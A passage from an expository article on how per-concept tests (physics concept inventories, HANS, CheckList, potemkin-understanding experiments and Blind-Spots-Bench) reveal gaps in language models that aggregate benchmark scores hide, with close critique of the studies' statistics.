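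A strong general factor therefore means that models rank in a similar order across subjects, but even the top-ranked model could still be weak in some of them. The total may be enough for choosing the better of two models, and few short category scores would pass Haberman's criterion when abilities correlate this closely. But a developer who wants to know whether a model understands the third law has to look at its score on third-law questions.

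That score is zero for every model in the invented table, which is easy to see before the factor analysis discards the score. The developer would still have to rule out faulty questions, for instance by testing people on the same questions. The question about the drone and the boat was informative partly because most first-year students got it right.

Including people in the statistical analysis can have a similar effect. Other researchers later extended Epoch AI's index from one dimension to four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. They also added several groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both patterns.

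The data for this extension included scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The analysis arrived at these four dimensions only after the researchers built in assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The exact positions are therefore uncertain, but the raw scores show a large difference between people and models on the puzzles, which a sample of only models could not have revealed.

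## Physics concept inventories given to language models

A test of a specific concept can reveal that every model lacks it, which a factor analysis can't do. Physics teachers had already written dozens of such tests, and they began giving them to chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023), the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer reported that ChatGPT answered 18 of the Force Concept Inventory's 30 questions correctly. This score of 60% is roughly that of a student who has only just grasped the basic ideas of mechanics.

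Early results by category were uneven. According to *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, an undated analysis, ChatGPT scored 88% on the Inventory's third-law questions but 23% on kinematics and 19% on the second law. Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, also found the later model GPT-4 strong on the third law, which many students get wrong. The low scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four second-law questions also count as kinematics in the 1992 classification, so ChatGPT's two worst categories probably share some wrong answers. The second-law score is also based on only four questions, and its 99% confidence interval runs from 0 to 45%.

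### Subjects and pictures in 54 inventories

Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 54 inventories from PhysPort, in up to 35 languages. The model saw screenshots of the questions and answered each one three times. In English it averaged 71%. Its averages by subject ranged from 85% in thermodynamics to 35% in laboratory skills, the only subject in which it did worse than the average student who had taken a course.

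Scores within a subject also varied widely. In quantum physics, GPT-4o scored 86% on one inventory and 32% on another that consists almost entirely of pictures of wave functions. Its worst result in optics was also on a highly visual test, about light rays. Kortemeyer and colleagues therefore sorted all the questions by whether a student needs a picture to answer them. GPT-4o got 81% right when there was no picture, 79% when the picture only repeated what the text said, and 49% when the picture was necessary. Adding a redundant picture barely lowered the score, so the difficulty seems to lie in extracting information from pictures. However, questions that need pictures may also be harder in other ways.

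One question in the Force Concept Inventory describes a ball swinging in a circle on a string. The string breaks, and the student chooses the ball's path from several drawn in the picture. GPT-4o answered this question 96 times across 32 languages, and it was right once and chose the same wrong path 88 times. Its written explanations were often physically reasonable, so a teacher who saw only its letter choices could be misled into thinking it did not know what happens to a moving object when a force stops acting.

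### Familiar questions and isomorphic ones

The Force Concept Inventory has circulated for decades, so its questions may be in a model's training data. In their 2026 talk *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*, Reid and Galloway examined whether this explains ChatGPT's success on the test. They first repeated Kortemeyer and colleagues' experiment with ten attempts at each question. GPT-4o again scored 69%, and GPT-5.2 scored 86%.

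Reid and Galloway then wrote isomorphic questions, which test the same concept as an existing question in a different setting, for five of the Inventory's text-only questions. If a model answers the original correctly but fails the new version, it may have recognised the original rather than understood the concept. They concluded that newer models are almost flawless on basic introductory physics. But five questions are too few to show how much of the 86% comes from familiarity, because a single wrong answer changes the score by 20 points. They also found that a model's reported confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct, since it sometimes reported 99% confidence on a question it always got wrong.

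Questions that a model always gets wrong are not rare. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 questions from the Inventory 100 times, allowing only a letter as the reply. It averaged 76%, but it got 14 of the questions right at least 98 times and never got three others right. On 26 questions about electricity and magnetism, it averaged 57% and never got two of them right.

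Deutsch and Oca also showed 38 engineering students two of GPT-5.1's wrong solutions, one from each test. Thirty-six students rejected the mechanics solution, and 34 rejected the electricity and magnetism solution. This makes it less likely that faulty questions caused these two failures.

### An unpublished inventory on relative motion

Tufino and colleagues avoided the problem of familiar questions by using a new inventory before it was published. Zamboni, Marzari and colleagues (2026) describe the inventory in *A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics*. It covers reference frames, the principle of relativity and the principle of equivalence, which is roughly the idea that free fall feels the same as having no gravity. Between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026, Tufino and colleagues collected 1,890 answers from GPT-5.2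 and two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the 21 questions and on the whole test. The Gemini models ran with reasoning on, so the last column is the fairer comparison for them.

| Question | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: drone and boat | 84 | 93 | 40 | 0 | 13 |
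| 15: liquid on a smooth slope | 21 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 90 |
| 16: liquid on a rough slope | 39 | 57 | 33 | 3 | 13 |
| 17: pendulum in free fall | 31 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 20: a spatial diagram | 53 | 93 | 13 | 10 | 50 |
| 21: orbital motion | 81 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 93 |
| All 21 questions | 62 | 97 | 89 | 73 | 86 |

In the abstract of their May 2026 preprint, Tufino and colleagues wrote that all three models "fail completely" on a few questions. This contradicts their table, in which Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 57% on every question and Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score was 13%. In the abstract of the version published in August, they wrote instead that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fall to near zero on some questions, while Flash still misreads certain diagrams.

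Flash's better record depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Tufino and colleagues ran the main experiment at 0.7, but Google recommends 1.0 for these models. At 1.0, Flash's score on question 16 fell from 57% to 23%, although it still did very well on nearly all the other questions.

### How a misread drawing leads to a wrong answer

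In question 4, the drone flies straight across the river while the boat moves along it. If the drone flies at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s, someone on the bridge sees the drone move at 4 m/s. Someone on the boat sees it move across at 4 m/s and backwards at 3 m/s, so its speed relative to the boat is √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s. The drone moves faster as seen from the boat than from the bridge, whatever the two speeds are.

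The drone's path looks diagonal on the page because the drawing is in perspective, but GPT-5.2 described it as actually diagonal. Suppose the drone moved at 4 m/s across the river and 3 m/s along it, in the same direction as the boat. Its speed relative to the bridge would be 5 m/s. Relative to the boat, its speed would be 4 m/s if the boat moved at 3 m/s, but √(4² + 7²), or about 8 m/s, if the boat moved at 10 m/s. The answer would depend on the boat's speed, so "impossible to determine" would be correct if the drawing showed what GPT-5.2 described.

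Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake in all 18 of its wrong answers. In 12 of them, it chose the same option as GPT-5.2. In the other six, it said that the drone moves more slowly as seen from the boat. In about four of these, it also assumed that boats are generally slower than drones, which is not in the question.

### Errors of seeing, physics and matching

Tufino and colleagues could trace these mistakes because the models had to describe the picture, reason about the physics and then choose a letter. The researchers made three yes-or-no judgements about each response:

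- whether the description of the picture was correct
- whether the physics was correct, even if the picture was misread
- whether the chosen letter followed from the reasoning

Two of the researchers independently judged the same 180 responses, all from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and disagreed on two. One person judged the rest, including all those from the Gemini models, so nobody checked agreement for those models.

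In every wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash misread the picture but applied the physics correctly. The errors from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off were more varied. Based on the percentages in the table, it gave 168 wrong answers, 114 of them on questions 4, 15, 16 and 20. Misread pictures were the main cause of errors on each of those four questions.

GPT-5.2 also made real mistakes in physics. Question 17 is about a pendulum with a rigid rod in free fall. The weight circles the pivot at a constant speed because the rod pulls it inwards and gravity no longer pulls it back. In 12 of its 30 answers, GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly but argued that the inward acceleration could not last. It concluded that the weight would move in a straight line and chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. All 17 of its wrong answers about orbital motion also came from faulty physics.

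GPT-5.2 answered the first question in the test correctly in only one of 30 attempts because of a single word in the English translation. The translation described a reference frame that moves with an object as "comoving", which the model often took to mean a frame that matches the object's velocity only for an instant. Replacing "comoving" with "attached" raised its score on the question to 80%. The average of 73% includes this second score and would have been about 70% with the original wording.

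A test that records only the chosen letters also misses mistakes behind correct answers. On question 15, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 responses but answered correctly every time, because the error affected only one of the wrong options. On question 16, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only one of 30 attempts. In that attempt, it argued that water in a container sliding down a rough slope would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, and then chose the right option only because it misread the pictures.

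### What reasoning repaired

Turning reasoning on removed most of GPT-5.2's mistakes in physics. Its score rose from 60% to 100% on the pendulum and from 43% to 93% on orbital motion, but barely improved on the drone question. Of the roughly 89 wrong answers that remained with reasoning set to high, 67 were on questions 4, 16 and 20.

The results only partly support Tufino and colleagues' conclusion that more reasoning can correct faulty physics but can't make up for a misread picture. On question 15, where GPT-5.2 had usually misread the picture, its score rose from 7% to 90% with more reasoning. On question 20, its score rose from 10% to 63% with a medium amount of reasoning, then fell to 50% with more. More reasoning evidently does help with some misread pictures. Tufino and colleagues did not classify the errors GPT-5.2 made with reasoning on, so the cause of its remaining failures on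 the drone question is inferred from the earlier responses.

### Topic scores that point to the wrong gap

The failures did not follow the inventory's topics. All three models scored close to 100% on 11 questions, including ones on inertial frames, the composition of velocities, free fall and orbits. GPT-5.2's failure on the drone question would lower its score for the principle of relativity, and its failures on the two liquids would lower its score for accelerating frames. Misread drawings were the main cause in both cases, which the topic scores would not reveal.

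Textbook problems show the same effect on a larger scale. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, five times on each of 1,203 problems from a standard textbook. It scored 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with pictures. The table shows its percentage scores for four of the 40 chapters, with the number of problems in brackets.

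| Chapter | Text only | With pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion along a straight line | 100 (25) | 46 (10) | 85 |
| Equilibrium and elasticity | 93 (6) | 59 (18) | 68 |
| Waves, part one | 93 (23) | 17 (7) | 74 |
| Gravitation | 99 (26) | 100 (8) | 99 |

o4-mini did well on the text-only problems in equilibrium and waves, although its totals in the last column suggest that it is weak in both chapters. Equilibrium has the lowest total partly because three-quarters of its problems come with pictures. Pictures caused no trouble in gravitation. Each score is based on few problems, and the problems with pictures may involve harder physics, but splitting each chapter by format still gives a better idea of where to look for gaps than the chapter score alone.

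Replacing the picture with an accurate description separates the two causes more directly. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, did this for five models from 2025. Given a description written by a person, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the picture. The other four models solved only 7 to 19% of theirs, so most of their failures probably had another cause.

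The 61% may be too high, because models sometimes solve a problem on a second attempt anyway. Jaiswal and colleagues also count identifying the relevant principle as part of reading a diagram, so their descriptions may have supplied some of the physics. Both problems would make pictures look like a bigger obstacle than they are, which strengthens the conclusion that the four weaker models also had trouble with the reasoning. Tufino and colleagues' finding therefore seems to apply mainly to models that already know the physics well.

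### Diagrams that newer models can read

"Reading diagrams" may also be too broad a category. For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave several models 15 university physics problems in November and December 2025. Each problem could be solved only by using its diagram. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics, and GPT-5.1 scored between 94% and 96% in each subject. Within weeks, Gemini 3 Pro answered the drone question correctly only 40% of the time.

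Donaldson and colleagues' 15 problems show that Gemini 3 Pro could read circuits and force diagrams well. Its trouble may be limited to certain kinds of drawing, such as scenes in perspective. Donaldson and colleagues concluded that visual complexity is no longer a fundamental barrier for the newest models, but 15 problems can't support such a broad conclusion.

In the same study, older models made a mistake much like the one about the drone. A diagram showed a horizontal force on an object on a slope, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that when a model can't extract a detail from a picture, it defaults to the most common version of the problem.

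A gap can also disappear or get worse from one version of a model to the next. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and withdrew its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, in March. When Tufino and colleagues repeated the test with the new model, the score on question 20 rose from 13% to 100%, while the score on the drone question fell from 40% to 17%. The new model ran at a different temperature and had less time to reason, so its training may not be the only reason for these changes.

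None of the models in these inventory studies came out after February 2026, and current ones may well read the drone drawing correctly. But models still seem to have trouble with pictures. In November 2026, *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* cited several comparisons in which models had difficulty interpreting pictures in physics. Kelly and colleagues also reported visual errors that month.

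Anyone who repeats the relative-motion test will have to consider whether it was in the models' training data. PhysPort now offers the test for download on its *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)* page, although only to teachers.

### Wrong answers that students seldom give

The models' wrong answers usually differed from the students'. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off made at least one mistake on 11 of the 21 questions, and its most common wrong option matched the students' on only four of them. None of those four was among the five questions that it got wrong more than half the time. The models' wrong answers were more similar to one another. All three models had the same most common wrong option on the drone question and on question 20.

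The difficult questions also differed between students and models. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between the students' scores and GPT-5.2's scores in the published table is only about 0.23. Students scored 31% on the pendulum question, one of their lowest results, but both Gemini models always got it right.

Tufino and colleagues also found that each model concentrated its answers on fewer options than the students did. This is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people, because it compares single answers from 267 students with 30 answers from one model. A student asked the same question 30 times might also repeat one wrong answer. The students took the test in Italian and the models in English, which may also have affected the options they chose.

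GPT-4o also repeated its wrong answers in Kortemeyer and colleagues' study. When it got a question wrong all three times, it gave the same answer each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% if it had picked at random among four wrong options. Students don't pick at random either. The repetition shows that something led GPT-4o to particular wrong answers, but doesn't establish that it was a misconception.

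These differences make a concept inventory's distractors much less useful for diagnosing models. When a student answers that the drone's speed can't be determined, a teacher might reasonably suspect that the student can't compare velocities without numbers, but GPT-5.2 chose the same option because it had misread the drawing.

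## Experiments that test models concept by concept

Concept inventories base their wrong answer options on students' mistakes, which poorly match the mistakes language models make. Some researchers instead guess how a model goes wrong and write items it would miss if the guess were right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another.

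### Sentences that defeat a shortcut

The usual benchmark for this task was MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). Each item has two sentences, and the model has to predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 84% after training on MNLI's examples.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT and similar models used a shortcut, answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains every word of the second. This shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 examples in MNLI's training data where it applies. It gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor".

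The test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on items where each shortcut gives the right answer and on items where it gives the wrong one.

| Answer "implies" if the second sentence is | Example where this fails | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
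| an unbroken string of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| a complete clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it works and five where it fails. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, which gave 30,000 items. They chose nouns and verbs that go together in any order, so a model could not rule out a sentence just for being absurd.

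BERT's separate scores on the six parts of HANS show that it answered "implies" nearly every time. The average of those scores is about 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so a developer who saw only the average might conclude that BERT was guessing. Even a diagnostic test can hide its main finding if its items are combined into one total.

Three linguists averaged 97% on these items, but 95 people recruited online averaged only 76%, even after the researchers excluded another 105 for failing simple control questions. But the online participants did about equally well whether the right answer was "implies" (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

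BERT seems to have had the grammatical knowledge it needed for HANS, since it did well on other tests that require finding a verb's subject. To see whether the training data caused the failures, McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This is very strong evidence that a total score can hide a gap, because the MNLI score barely changed when the gap was closed.

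The retraining did not give BERT a general understanding of these sentences, though. In a further experiment, the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training, including passive sentences that do imply their active versions. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". BERT had always got these right. After training that included only the misleading passives, it got every one wrong, apparently because it had learned that a passive sentence never implies an active one.

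### Later models on the same test

Newer models do much better on HANS. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave GPT-4 samples of the items where the shortcuts fail. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on rearranged words, 74% on unbroken strings and 80% on complete clauses, and 86% on a sample of MNLI. Google's Gemini Pro scored 98%, 49% and 47% on the same three categories, and 76% on MNLI. Splitting the test by shortcut was still informative, because both models handled rearranged words well but did worse on the other two categories.

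A year later, Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, reported that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. That is a gap of 9 points, compared with about 29 for BERT. HANS has been public since 2019, so contamination might explain part of the improvement. But Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found almost no trace of HANS items in the training data of two models they had built in the style of Meta's Llama 3.

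Min and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's HANS score without improving the model. When they gave it a formal outline of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The outlines exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o more likely to answer that one did not imply the other. That tendency raised its score on HANS, which targets models that answer "implies" too readily. A model could similarly score higher on a diagnostic test by replacing one bias with the opposite bias.

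### Negation in film reviews and in purpose-built sentences

HANS tests one suspected weakness in depth. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is a method for testing many. It borrows from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. The tester draws up a grid with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events, and fills it with up to three kinds of test:

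- simple sentences with an obvious answer
- changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one city with another
- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet at an airline

One template for testing negation combines a negative phrase, a positive verb and a noun, as in "I didn't love the food". A program that classifies text as positive or negative should label this sentence negative. Google's commercial service failed on 76% of the sentences from this template.

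Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook, after training both on a benchmark of film reviews. BERT scored 92.7% on the whole benchmark and RoBERTa 94.8%. On the roughly 18% of reviews that contain a negation, they scored 91.5% and 93.9%. A developer who calculated a negation score from these existing reviews would have found almost nothing wrong.

The purpose-built sentences gave a different result, at least for BERT. The table shows how often each model failed, in percent.

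| Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| That cabin crew is extraordinary. (no negation) | 0 | 0.2 |
| The food is not poor. | 13 | 3 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 85 | 7 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 74 | 30 |

The first row shows that models trained on film reviews can handle sentences about airlines, so the change of topic doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that real reviews contain other clues. Someone who writes that a film isn't funny will usually complain about something else too, so a model can classify the review correctly without accounting for the "isn't". In the purpose-built sentences, the answer depends only on the negation.

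Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that both models fail simple negation tests describes BERT much better than RoBERTa. RoBERTa did fail on 95% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should count as neutral. But neither model had learned to give a neutral answer, because the film-review benchmark has only positive and negative labels, so this failure is weak evidence of a problem with negation.

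CheckList's categories also helped people think of things to test. Eighteen researchers and engineers each spent two hours looking for faults in a version of BERT that judges whether two questions mean the same. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 serious faults, compared with 5.5 for those who had a short list of capabilities and 6.2 for those who also had templates. Each group had only six people, but a team at Microsoft also found many unknown faults in its commercial model during a five-hour session with CheckList, even though it already had its own benchmark for negation.

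More recent models do better on such tests. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) altered sentences that express an opinion and grouped the changes under similar capabilities. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84 to 88% of the altered items, depending on the capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74 to 90%. The two models scored between 86 and 94% on the original sentences. Gemini did worst on the order of events, with 13 errors in 50 items.

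### Defining a concept and using it

Each CheckList template tests a concept in only one kind of sentence, and the choice of sentence can greatly affect the result. RoBERTa never treated questions about someone's life before and after becoming an agent as the same question, but it made this mistake 34% of the time with questions about eating before and after 10pm. A tester who used only the first template would have concluded that RoBERTa understood "before" and "after".

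Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argued in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. People who see a machine recognise one instance tend to assume it would recognise others, as a person would. Odouard and Mitchell therefore proposed grouping test items by concept and varying everything else. They tried this on two collections of visual puzzles and found weaknesses that the ordinary test sets had not revealed.

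Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why that assumption works for people and may fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few exam questions can rule them all out. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that does this a keystone set.

Suppose that people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others accept any poem with three lines. Both groups would accept a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, so only people who understand the concept would reject it. The single question of whether that poem is a haiku is therefore a keystone for people. But a model that rejected every poem would also answer it correctly.

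The formal definition uses a function f that labels every text relevant to a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone set if it is a smallest set for which

f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere, for every f that a person might hold

A model has "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian legend, if its f agrees with f* on S but not everywhere.

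A keystone set therefore works for models if they can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that human tests are valid for models only in that case, which is too strong, because a model could have a misunderstanding that no person has and still fail the keystone questions. For instance, a model that accepted every poem about nature as a haiku would wrongly accept a 5-8-5 poem about a pond. A human test misleads only when a model misunderstands the concept but still answers that test correctly, and experiments have to show how often that happens.

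In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to judge whether an example was valid, produce an example or edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote a line that did not rhyme where it should have. It then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

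The published "potemkin rate" is based on the share of wrong answers a model gives about concepts it defined correctly. For tasks where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that share, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The table converts the average rates back into unadjusted percentages. Its last two rows come from tests in which the models judged their own answers.

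| Task | Published rate | Wrong or inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Critics have objected that doubling the error rate makes the numbers look worse than they are. If a model knows the answer to some yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, it gets half of its guesses wrong, so twice the error rate estimates how often it had to guess. But many readers will take 0.55 to mean that the models misjudged 55% of the examples, when they misjudged 28%. The rates for producing and editing examples are not doubled, so halving them would be a mistake.

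A more serious objection is that people can also define concepts they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone, reasoning that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Mazur's students are a direct counterexample, since all could recite Newton's third law but many did not believe it.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to define a concept and judge several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about the concept. Adding these requirements improved the results only modestly. But the ten-question test is demanding if passing means getting every question right, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each one correctly would pass only 35% of the time.

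The researchers also didn't test people. They published examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people who can define "sunk cost fallacy" would recognise one. Some labels also depended on judgement. Behavioural scientists decided which psychological biases appeared in 40 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

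The experiment is therefore good evidence that defining a concept correctly doesn't reliably show that a model can use it. It is much weaker evidence that models fail in ways people don't, because many people can also define concepts they can't use.

### Models that disagree with themselves

The last two rows of the table come from tests that need no human labels. In one, a model generated either an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%.

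The other test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, answered them, and graded its answers in separate queries. For example, a version of Anthropic's Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered it, and rejected its own answer. To catch models that approve of everything, Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model write slightly wrong answers and grade those.

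Mancoridis and colleagues describe the resulting rate of 0.62 as a lower bound. They reason that if the model rejects its own answer, it was wrong either when it answered or when it graded, but the test doesn't count mistakes when the model approves a wrong answer.

This holds only if every contradiction comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model can also contradict itself because it made a calculation error, wrote an ambiguous question or produced a correct answer that was supposed to be slightly wrong. The doubled figure is also not a lower bound on the share of mistaken answers, since the models contradicted themselves in only 31% of cases.

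People contradict themselves too. When Lasry and colleagues gave students the Force Concept Inventory twice within a week, the students changed 31% of their answers, though this figure and the one for models measure different things. Measures of self-contradiction also don't always agree with other measures of understanding. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was better than the older DeepSeek-V3 at recognising its own examples but worse at grading its own answers.

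### Questions collected because models failed them

Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *Blind-Spots-Bench* from chatbots' failures, whereas the tests described so far began with a concept or a suspected weakness. In October 2025, they asked students in a graduate AI course in Lausanne for five questions each that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They removed duplicates, questions that were too hard and questions that models easily solved, then sorted the remaining 235 into 12 skills under three headings and tested 38 models on them.

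The table shows the percentage scores of two of the strongest models on questions that call for a written answer. The last two rows are skills under the first heading.

| Category | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and space | 43 | 66 | 56 |
| Abstract reasoning | 57 | 82 | 85 |
| Language and knowledge | 52 | 84 | 84 |
| Spatial reasoning | 16 | 88 | 73 |
| Counting what is in a picture | 21 | 57 | 51 |

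The models seem to share a weakness on the counting questions, where none scored above 60%. Because 20 of the 21 questions include a picture, the benchmark can't distinguish trouble with counting from trouble with interpreting the picture. As with the physics inventories, the category describes the skill a question asks for, which may not be the skill the model lacks.

Some of the finer comparisons rest on very few questions. Santelmo and colleagues report that a large version of Google's Gemma 4 did about 8% worse than a small one at ignoring irrelevant information. Each model answered the seven questions in this category four times, so the difference is about two answers out of 28.

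Nobody measured how well people do on these questions, and some of the published examples are not easy. In one, the task is to find non-zero whole numbers that satisfy an equation full of exponentials and logarithms. The equation simplifies to a⁹ + b⁹ = c⁹, which has no such solution by Fermat's Last Theorem. People can also get simple-looking questions wrong, as those recruited online did with a quarter of the sentences in HANS.

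The way the students collected the questions is also a problem. They were looking for questions that the leading models of the time failed, but GPT-5, which had come out two months before they began, scored 71% on the text-only questions. It scored only 38% on the questions with pictures. The students may have used other models, or GPT-5 with less time to reason. Some of the failures they saw were probably also chance errors that did not recur.

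Suppose Model A has a 95% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks, while Model B always succeeds on 950 of them and always fails on the other 50. Both score about 95%, and a student who collects their failures would get about 50 tasks from each. If the student runs those tasks again, Model A succeeds on about 95% of them and Model B on none. Only Model B's failures could indicate a missing competence, and the student can't know this without repeating the tasks.

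Even for Model B, the collection doesn't show how common the failures are. All 50 tasks are failures, whether the student tried 1,000 tasks to find them or 100,000. Kelly and colleagues' elementary prompts have the same limitation, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one trial model had failed. The limitation is milder in CheckList because its testers wrote their items without knowing how models would answer, but Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of the tests with high failure rates.

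Comparisons between models can still be valid despite this kind of selection. Open models scored as much as about 10 points lower on Blind-Spots-Bench than closed models with similar scores on a broad index of other benchmarks, so the index did not reveal this weakness. The students were mainly trying to defeat two leading chatbots. If these were closed models, as seems likely, the selection worked against closed models, and the real difference may be larger.

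How much a gap matters depends on how often the relevant cases occur. McCoy and colleagues counted these cases for HANS and found that only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, less than 0.1%, contradict the broadest shortcut. This explains why BERT scored the same on MNLI with or without the shortcut. The same shortcut could cause frequent mistakes in a contract full of clauses that begin with "if" and "unless".

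## Benchmark results broken down by skill

Anyone who has a model's answers to a benchmark can sort the questions by skill, even if the benchmark wasn't designed around a suspected weakness, and few are. Didolkar and colleagues did this in 2024 for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The overall score was 54%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as an example of how a total score can hide specific weaknesses.

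A 47-point spread between topics is much too wide to be due to chance, unless each topic has only a handful of questions. But the lowest-scoring topic may simply have the hardest questions, in which case its score doesn't reveal a gap in the model's abilities that the total hides.

### Hard topics and missing skills

Even a model with a single general ability can have very unequal topic scores if the topics differ in difficulty. Under the item response formula with a discrimination of a = 1, a model of average ability (θ = 0) gets 74% right in a topic whose items have a difficulty of b = −1.05, and 27% right in a topic where b = 0.99. This difference in difficulty, about two standard deviations, is enough to produce the whole spread that Didolkar and colleagues found. MATH's topics range from prealgebra to precalculus, which students take years apart, so they probably do differ in difficulty.

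Other models' scores help separate the two explanations. If models with similar totals also score about 27% on the topic, its questions are probably hard for any model at that level. If they average 45%, this model has a weakness that its total doesn't show. Like factor analysis, this comparison can't reveal a gap that all the models share.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the MATH problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. The paper doesn't compare these two figures with other models' scores, so the lower score could reflect a weakness in trigonometry or just harder problems.

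### Three ways to sort the questions

EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues' method, builds a tree of skills for any benchmark in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and describes the required skill in a phrase.
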